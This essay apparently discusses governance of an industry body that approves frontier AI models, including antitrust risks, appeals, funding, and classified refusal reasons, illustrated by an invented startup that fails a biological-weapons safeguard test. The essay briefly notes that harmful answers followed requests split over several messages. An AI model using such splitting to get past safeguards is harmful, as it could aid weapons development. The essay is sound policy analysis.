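A courtroom-style hearing is a slow way to decide whether a test was accurate. For most disputes, an independent laboratory could repeat the test while the panel read both sides' written arguments. The agency could then have 21 days to decide an appeal, and should check whether the result was right, because a body can follow every step of its procedure and still misread a test.

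### 8. Publishing times and refusals

The body should publish each year how long it took to decide each type of application and how each application ended, including withdrawals. Useful categories are first-time and repeat applicants, large and small developers, and open-weight and closed models. The median and longest waits are more informative than the average.

With so few developers, such figures are easy to misread. Suppose the body refuses two of three applications from newcomers and two of 20 from members. If the four refusals had fallen at random among the 23 applications, at least two would have gone to newcomers about 7% of the time. That is suspicious but far from proof of discrimination, since the newcomers' models may have been less safe.

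Small numbers also make it easy to work out who was refused, which could hurt a developer that is about to fix the problem. The body could publish its figures six months late but give the agency the full records immediately.

### Separate money for standards and tests

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three parts and fund each separately. One organization would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, using no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering organization MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would run the tests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing a research institute such as RAND, which can handle classified work, with a civil-rights organization such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Each company would make a single commitment, lasting several years, to provide both money and access to its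 models, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

A dispute over antivirus software shows why the people who write a test should be independent of the companies that have to pass it. In 2018, NSS Labs, which tested security products, sued several vendors and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. Most of the organization's members were vendors, and they had outvoted the testers to adopt a standard that let vendors see test plans in advance. NSS alleged that this let vendors prepare their products for the test, and that the vendors had agreed not to deal with testers who ignored the standard.

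The organization claimed the protection that Congress gave balanced standards bodies in 2004. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) replied that the organization should have to prove it was balanced. It also pointed out that a 70% voting requirement does not produce consensus if one group has overwhelming voting power. Incumbents that helped write an AI body's test might know the questions in advance when a newcomer would not, so outsiders should write new questions after the incumbents' engineers have given their advice.

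American accounting gives a rough idea of the cost. The Financial Accounting Standards Board's 2026 budget for writing standards is $55.3 million. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit public companies, has a budget of $362 million, according to CFO Dive. So writing standards is much cheaper than checking compliance, and Congress could fund it without a large new program. Testing AI models might cost much less than inspecting audits because there are few frontier models, or it might cost more if each model needs months of expert work.

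Both accounting boards rely on compulsory fees from the companies that use their services or follow their rules. This falls short of the full separation Nguyen and colleagues want, but a company cannot stop paying because it dislikes a decision. The supervising agency can still apply pressure. The SEC cut the oversight board's 2026 budget by 9.4% and its chair's pay by 52%, and some observers saw the budget cut as an attempt to weaken enforcement. A budget fixed for several years would give an AI body some protection from such pressure.

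Separation has drawbacks for an entrant too. The entrant would have to deal with three organizations, and each could blame another for a delay. People who write standards but never run tests may also write standards that nobody can test.

There are less ambitious ways to loosen the incumbents' control over testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that an independent nonprofit manage a shared fund, which could also ease antitrust worries about competitors pooling money. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would require liability insurance, so that insurers had their own money at risk. But insurers might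 charge newcomers more for lacking a safety record, which could make insurance another entry barrier.

### When the full reason is too dangerous to disclose

Suppose testers find that a model can design a pathogen by a method no published work describes. A detailed refusal letter would tell readers how to make a weapon. But if the industry body can withhold its reasons whenever it cites security, it can refuse any developer without justifying the decision.

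Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Most applicants could still get enough in a confidential letter to correct the problem or challenge the result:

- the standard the model failed, and the general type of danger
- the score, the pass mark and the number of attempts
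- the testers' time, tools and expertise
- the circumstances in which the safeguards failed, such as long conversations or requests in a particular language
- what the developer must show in a retest, and the earliest date for it

The letter would omit the requests that worked and the model's answers. An independent expert with a security clearance should repeat the test and confirm that the letter describes the result fairly.

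The developer already has the model, so it may be able to reproduce the dangerous answer itself. The secrecy then mainly protects against the letter leaking. But if the testers relied on intelligence about a particular terrorist group, the developer could not discover that on its own. It should then be able to choose, from a list, a representative with security clearance who would see the evidence and argue the developer's case without repeating the details. Without such a list, a newcomer would be at a disadvantage, because large incumbents may already employ people with clearances.

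In a few cases even the type of danger may be secret. The agency, not the industry body, should then refuse the developer and take responsibility for the decision. The developer still could not easily challenge it, but its competitors would not have made it in secret. The agency should reconsider the secrecy every six months and publish how often it refuses developers this way, since Nguyen and colleagues warn that national-security designations expand when nobody defines their limits.

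### An invented case: Linnet's first frontier model

Linnet is an invented company, as are all the dates and figures in this example. It has 60 employees and $40 million in the bank, and spends $6 million a month. On March 6, 2028, it applies for approval of its first frontier model.

Engineers from three incumbents helped write one of the safeguard tests. Testers send 200 requests for help with biological weapons, and a model passes if it answers no more than 10. The incumbents train their models to refuse. Linnet instead removed most of the dangerous biology from its training data, so its model answers more often but frequently gets the science wrong. It answers 31 of the requests and fails the test.

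In the badly designed version of the body, a committee of five decides whom to admit, and three of its members work for the incumbents. The statute sets no deadline, provides no agency review and does not mention antitrust law.

On March 20, the committee asks how Linnet trained the model, and the incumbents' employees read the answer. If an incumbent copies the method, Linnet could sue for misuse of a trade secret. It would have to prove that the method was secret and that the incumbent took it from the application instead of developing it independently. Linnet has no boycott claim yet, because nobody has refused it anything.

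On June 5, a staff member phones to say that the model "did not meet the safeguard standard". Linnet could challenge the test, but under *Eliason* it would have to prove discrimination or show that the body's conduct as a whole was manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable. Discrimination is hard to show because the incumbents' models took the same test. Linnet's better argument is that the test counts useless answers as dangerous. To prove this, it would need experts to examine the 31 answers, which the committee has not shown to Linnet.

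On June 12, Linnet asks in writing for its results and a hearing. Two weeks later the committee refuses both, citing confidentiality. The refusal gives Linnet its strongest claim, because its position now resembles Silver's. The statute lets the body refuse unsafe models, but hiding the score from the model's own developer does not improve safety. Linnet would have to prove that competitors acted together, that the refusal would be an illegal boycott if the statute did not exist, and that it had asked for an explanation, which its letter proves. Linnet can also easily show that the body controls something essential, since no one can release a frontier model without approval.

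On September 1, the committee votes four to one against Linnet, gives no reasons, and invites it to reapply in January. Linnet has less than $5 million left, which will not last the month, and it sues.

Linnet must connect each defendant to the agreement. In the NSS case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* dismissed the claims against one vendor, ESET, partly because it had voted against the standard. The order also dismissed the claims against the standards organization, which had only adopted an optional standard. NSS could have amended its complaint, but NSS Labs (2019) announced in December that it had dropped its suit. An incumbent whose employee voted to admit Linnet would probably win dismissal for a similar reason. The body itself would not, because its decision is binding. In NSS, the judge also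 found no decision applying the per se rule to standard-setting of that kind, so Linnet should be ready to prove market power and harm to competition under the rule of reason.

Linnet also needs an injunction quickly. A judge will hesitate to order the release of a model that failed a biological weapons test, and may require stronger proof than usual because Linnet has never been on the market. Linnet would do better to ask for its test results and a prompt retest.

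Damages are the hardest part of the lawsuit. Biologists examine the 31 answers and find 17 useless and 14 dangerous. The body argues that it would have had to refuse the model anyway. Linnet replies that 11 of the 14 came from one weakness, which it could have fixed in three weeks if anyone had told it. That is a good answer, but Linnet still has to prove how much it would have earned from a product it never sold, and it will probably go bankrupt before it gets the chance.

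In the well-designed version, Linnet has the same model and takes the same test. Staff decide within 45 days, the agency can review any decision, and the statute expressly preserves antitrust law. The standard allows a model to give useful help with up to 10 of 200 requests, and the body accepts the refusal test as one way to meet the standard.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | What Linnet could claim, and what it must prove |
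|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Linnet applies and pays $30,000. Staff test the model on Linnet's computers. | A trade-secret claim if staff pass information to a competitor. It must prove the leak and the competitor's use of it. |
| April 3 | Staff report 31 answers, against a limit of 10, and describe the types of request. Linnet asks for an assessment of how useful the answers were. | No claim over admission yet, because staff have not decided. |
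| April 14 | Outside biologists find 14 useful answers. | It can dispute their grades, and must show that at least four are wrong. |
| April 20 | Staff refuse the model in writing. They explain that 11 of the 14 useful answers followed requests split over several messages. | An appeal to the panel and the agency, in which it must show a wrong result or unequal treatment. An antitrust suit is possible, but it must prove that the refusal unreasonably harmed competition. |
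| May 8 | Linnet has fixed the weakness. In a retest with 200 new requests, the model gives 3 useful answers. | None, unless staff refuse the retest or delay it without a good reason. |
| May 12 | Staff approve the model. | None over admission. |

Linnet gets its approval after 67 days, having spent about $13 million. Its antitrust claim over the April refusal would probably have failed, and should have, because the model was unsafe.

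### A body too afraid to refuse

Treble damages can also push a body towards admitting dangerous models. Suppose staff are 90% sure that a model is too dangerous. If they refuse it and are wrong, the developer might prove $60 million in losses, and the body would owe triple that, or $180 million. A 10% chance of that costs the body $18 million on average. If they approve the model and it helps someone cause a disaster, the victims bear most of the loss, and the body may owe nothing.

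In the 1986 law on doctors, Congress found that the threat of damages, including treble damages, "unreasonably discourages" doctors from reviewing their colleagues. The law protects reviewers from most damages claims if they made a reasonable effort to learn the facts, followed a fair procedure, and reasonably believed that their decision was warranted and would improve care. Government antitrust suits can still go ahead. A doctor who brings a frivolous suit and loses may have to pay the reviewers' legal costs. In an emergency, a hospital can suspend a doctor at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

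An AI statute could copy much of this, but it should not protect competitors who take part in a decision. The U.S. Congress also excluded such competitors from protection in its 2004 law on standards bodies. The AI statute could shield the body's own staff from damages and limit the body's liability for a wrongful refusal to actual rather than treble damages. A wrongly refused entrant would recover less, but it could still get an injunction.

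The appeals process can create the same bias. Developers will appeal refusals but not wrongful approvals, so the reviewers will correct only wrongful refusals. The agency should therefore examine a sample of approvals each year and be able to suspend an approval.

### Warning signs for an outside reviewer

Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so a reviewer should ask for the records before concluding anything.

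The body may be protecting incumbents if:

- an applicant's competitors vote on its case, score its tests or read its files
- a standard requires a method that members already use, and the body has never accepted an alternative
- members get waivers, extra retests or an early look at test questions
- first-time applicants wait much longer than members, or withdraw more often
- staff can restart or stop the clock as often as they like
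- refusals omit the standard, the score or the pass mark
- the body cites security mostly against newcomers, and no independent expert checks the evidence
- a few companies could cut off its money
- the agency has a long backlog of appeals, or has never examined the substance of one

It may be too afraid of lawsuits if:

- it has never refused or restricted a model, although outside testers find serious dangers in models it approved
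- it retests an unchanged model until it passes, and counts only the best score
- it lowers a pass mark or grants a waiver soon after a developer threatens to sue
- staff who recommend a refusal must get a lawyer's permission, while those who recommend approval need none
- nobody outside the body can ask for a review of an approval
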